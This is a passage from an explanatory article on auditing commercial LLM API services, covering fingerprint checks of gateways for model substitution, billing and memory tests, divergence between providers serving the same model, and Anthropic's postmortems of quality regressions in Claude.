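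The researchers do not extend these results to the 14 services they did not test. The audit also does not show that any of the 187 papers is wrong, since their authors may have used other models or services, or the same services at another time. Zhang and colleagues call a mismatch between the advertised name and the fingerprint a "deceptive model claim", but they say this does not establish what the operator intended.

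### Ten commercial gateways

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, presented in October 2026, covers 10 services that sell access to models from many developers through a single API. The researchers developed GateScope, which checks a gateway's answers, its handling of long conversations, its bills and its response times.

To check the answers, the researchers collected 15,840 responses from 24 models through official APIs and trained a classifier to recognise each model. The questions covered mathematics, science, recent events and geography, and asked for the reasoning steps and final answer in a fixed format. The classifications were based on whether the answer was right, the number of reasoning steps and the layout. On official answers to the questions chosen for the audit, the classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect.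 They didn't mistake any of five unfamiliar models for a known one.

The classifier for GPT-5 recognised 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own API as GPT-5. Of the nine gateways that offered the model, five scored between 89% and 97%, and the other four scored 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%. The gateway that scored 35% for GPT-5 scored 86% for GPT-4o, so whatever caused the low figure did not affect all models equally.

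The researchers describe substitution as a possibility, because an added system prompt or a shorter reasoning limit could change the same features without changing the model. If every unrecognised answer did come from a substitute, the gateway with 48% would be sending about half its GPT-5 requests to another model.

The second check was a scripted 25-turn conversation. The researchers told the model that it was a toy expert whose favourite toy was LEGO, later changed the favourite to Transformers, and asked about both after long stretches on other subjects. They ran the script five times per model at each gateway. Through the official API, GPT-4o passed every time. At one gateway, it passed in only one of the five runs at turn 24 and two of the five at turn 25, perhaps because the gateway was dropping earlier parts of the conversation.

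Poor memory isn't always suspicious, though. The official GPT-4o-mini passed only one of five checks at turn 24, while one gateway's version passed four. The researchers suggest the gateway might have served a different model. With five runs each, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

The billing check does not require inferring which model is running. For GPT-4o, eight gateways charged what their published prices and token counts implied, while one charged 7.6% more and another 62.8% more. A gateway could still overcharge and pass this check by reporting too many tokens. One of the eight reported 82% more output tokens than the official API for the same script, which could mean that its answers were longer or that its count was inflated.

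Response times were the weakest evidence. The gateway with the lowest GPT-5 share also had unusually erratic response times for GPT-4o, but the researchers measured from a single location and could not separate the gateway's behaviour from network delays. They also did not name the gateways, so outsiders can't easily repeat the audit on the same services. The audit shows that gateways differed greatly over one period, but not how many replaced models.

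### One model at different providers

OpenRouter often sent requests for one model to several providers, so Bruckner could use the July 2026 census to compare 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. The typical distance between their one-word answers was 0.227, compared with 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between different models.

Ten of the 34 pairs (29%) diverged strongly. Bruckner counted a pair as strongly divergent if it was further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Those closest pairs are likely to include closely related models, so two providers' versions of a model could exceed the cutoff and still be more alike than most pairs of different models. Cloudflare's and Parasail's versions of Llama 3.2 3B diverged most, at a distance of 0.716, which is much further apart than two different models usually are.

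A comparison of two providers can't show which, if either, has departed from the original. Bruckner points out that updated weights, permitted quantization and caching can all cause differences between providers. The distance between GPT-4 on OpenAI's own service and on Microsoft's Azure was 0.392. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models under licence, so a different release or configuration seems a much more likely cause than a cheap substitute.

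The census's other notable anomaly was that Writer's Palmyra X5 was indistinguishable from Qwen3-235B on this measure. This raises a question about where Palmyra came from, which is separate from whether customers receive it. Writer may have built Palmyra on Qwen's weights, in which case the issue would be whether it disclosed this. The test used one-word answers, so it can't show whether the two models differ on longer tasks.

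### When the developer's own service gets worse

Customers can get worse answers even when they buy the right model from its developer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how this happened with Claude in August and September 2025.

The first bug, introduced on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts, where the answers were worse. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others.

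The second bug put stray Thai or Chinese characters into some answers. The third came from a fault in the software that prepares Claude to run on one type of chip. It sometimes excluded the most likely token, but only with certain batch sizes and configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Users were right that something had changed, but in early August Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it did not immediately connect them to the traffic change. Users' reports could not reveal the cause, and they contradicted one another because each bug affected different models and servers at different rates. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load.

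The company's own tests missed the problem too, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Its early public statements gave little idea of the scale. A notice quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) on 9 September mentioned only "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Three days later, Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the affected models.

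An outside audit might not have done better at first, because 200 requests to Sonnet 4 in early August would have included only one or two misrouted ones on average. The official API would also have been a poor reference. On Amazon's service, misrouting never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests and the other two bugs did not occur, so an auditor who found a difference between the two services at the end of August might have blamed Amazon for a fault in Anthropic's own API.

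Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 to three changes in the product and found that neither the API nor the model's weights had changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). One change, on 4 March, lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. The Decoder reports that internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, but users soon said that the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

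Another change was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive, according to the postmortem quoted by Willison (2026). A user who suspected a cheaper model and tested Anthropic's API would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in the program that sent the requests.
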